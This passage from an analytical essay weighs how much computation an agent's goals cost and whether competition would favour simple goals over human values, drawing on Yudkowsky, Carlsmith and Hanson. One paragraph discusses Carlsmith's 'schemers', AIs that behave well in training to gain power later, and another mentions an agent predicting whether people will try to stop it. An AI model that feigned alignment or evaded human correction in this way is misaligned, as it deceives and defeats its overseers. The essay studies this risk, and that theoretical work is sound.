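New kinds of cases increase scoring's share of the computation. A more capable agent will face questions its values don't clearly settle, such as whether two copies of the same mind get two votes, or what people owe to animals they have made more intelligent. Suppose one decision in a thousand raises such a question and takes 100,000 operations to judge. Scoring then takes about 110 operations per decision on average instead of 10, and its share rises from 1% to 10%. But the agent only has to work out each answer once, and can then apply it to every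 similar case. The average would stay high only if new kinds of questions kept appearing as fast as new decisions. That seems unlikely for an agent doing mostly routine work, but it might be true of one that was changing the world quickly.

The choice of goal can also affect how much computation an agent needs for prediction. An agent that wants people to flourish has to predict how its plans will affect their friendships and health, whereas a paperclip maker only has to predict the number of paperclips. The difference is smaller than it looks while people have power, because the paperclip maker then has to predict whether they will try to stop it.

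A goal that is short to write can also take extra reasoning to pursue. Carlsmith discusses this in connection with "schemers", AIs that would behave well in training in order to get power later. Many different goals could motivate scheming, so if training favours simple goals, it has more scheming goals to select from, which is an argument for expecting schemers. But Carlsmith also considers the counterargument that schemers have to do reasoning that other models don't, such as deciding whether to play along with the training. If training also rewards speed, that counts in favour of an AI whose goal is what its developers asked for, even if this goal takes longer to describe.

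### Goals that are too hard to pursue

The orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, has always had a qualification about computation. Yudkowsky states it as "Goal-directed agents are as tractable as their goals." His example is an agent that wants a SHA-512 hash of the quantum state of the universe to be zero as often as possible. SHA-512 scrambles any input into 512 bits, and the only known way to get a particular output is to keep trying inputs. Nobody could work out how to achieve this goal, even if they were offered money to do it.

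A goal can be short to describe and quick to check but still hard to achieve. Suppose the goal is to find a text file whose 512-bit hash is zero. The goal takes one sentence to describe and needs no unpacking, and a laptop can check a short file in microseconds. But finding such a file by trial and error would take about 2^512, or 10^154, attempts.

Yudkowsky also excludes contradictory goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. *General purpose intelligence* goes further and says the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. For example, an agent that wants to be stupid may start out intelligent but won't stay that way. Human values mostly don't have these problems, although some of them conflict, such as freedom and security, and an agent can only trade these off against each other.

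The thesis therefore doesn't imply that all goals take the same amount of computation to pursue. The formulas that support it most clearly describe agents that are larger than their surroundings and have huge amounts of computing power. Yudkowsky argues that there is no known reason why practical versions of them should exist for agents that want worthwhile happiness but not for agents that want paperclips. He is right that human values have no special status here, but two practical agents could still differ in speed. If a paperclip maker can judge its plans with less computation, it will be faster, which is consistent with the thesis.

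### When competition would favour simpler goals

How much this difference matters in a contest between agents depends on its size and on how long the contest lasts. Suppose two groups of agents copy themselves as fast as they can get hardware, and differ only in the memory their values take up. The first group's values take up almost none. The second group's values make its agents larger and its growth proportionally slower. After the first group has doubled 100 times, the second would be 0.0002% behind if its values took up 30 kilobytes, and 0.17% behind if they took up 25 MB. With 8 GB, the first group would be 1.7 times as large as the second. With a terabyte, the second group would have doubled only 50 times, and the first would be about 10^15 times as large.

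A group that started with a kilogram of machinery and doubled it a hundred times would have more than half the mass of the Sun. An overhead of under 1% would therefore leave the second group with more than half the size it could otherwise have reached in any race within the solar system. Competition over memory alone would strongly favour simple goals only if values were near the top of the estimated range and agents had to keep them in fast memory.

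Small agents are an exception. While 25 MB is negligible in a terabyte, it takes up 2.5% of a 1 GB program running on a cheap device, and 8 GB wouldn't fit. If many small, fast agents did most of the work in an economy and couldn't consult a larger system in time, their designers would be under pressure to give them crude goals. For example, a trading program that has to respond in microseconds doesn't have time to evaluate how a trade would affect the pensioners on the other side.

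Agents with complex values can also postpone most of the computation those values require. A group that wants to create happy lives has the same reason as any other group to gather resources first, so it could expand at nearly full speed and consult the details of its values later. While expanding, it would need to store those values and protect them from errors, which takes few resources, but it would seldom have to use them.

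Some values don't allow restraint to be postponed until competition is over. Someone who cares about honesty has to be honest while competing, and someone who cares about the people already living on a piece of land can't build over them and make amends afterwards. The cost of such values has little to do with their length. A rule against deceiving customers takes one line, but if deception raises profits by 5%, following the rule costs more than six times as much as the 0.8% overhead of 8 GB. The rule may also recover its cost, because customers who know about it are more willing to buy. Competition favours whichever goals allow the most profitable behaviour, and these may be simpler or more complicated than human values.

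How much run-time overhead matters also depends on the strength of competition. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, argues that the strategies and goals of our descendants, as they compete for new resources, will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but there is little coordination on larger scales, so natural selection strongly influences which behaviour survives. If our descendants are equally uncoordinated, even a modest overhead could matter in a long enough contest. If they can enforce agreements, for example to punish anyone who gains land by killing its inhabitants, agents that keep to human values can carry extra overhead without losing ground. A single dominant agent could carry it indefinitely, provided it had those values to begin with.
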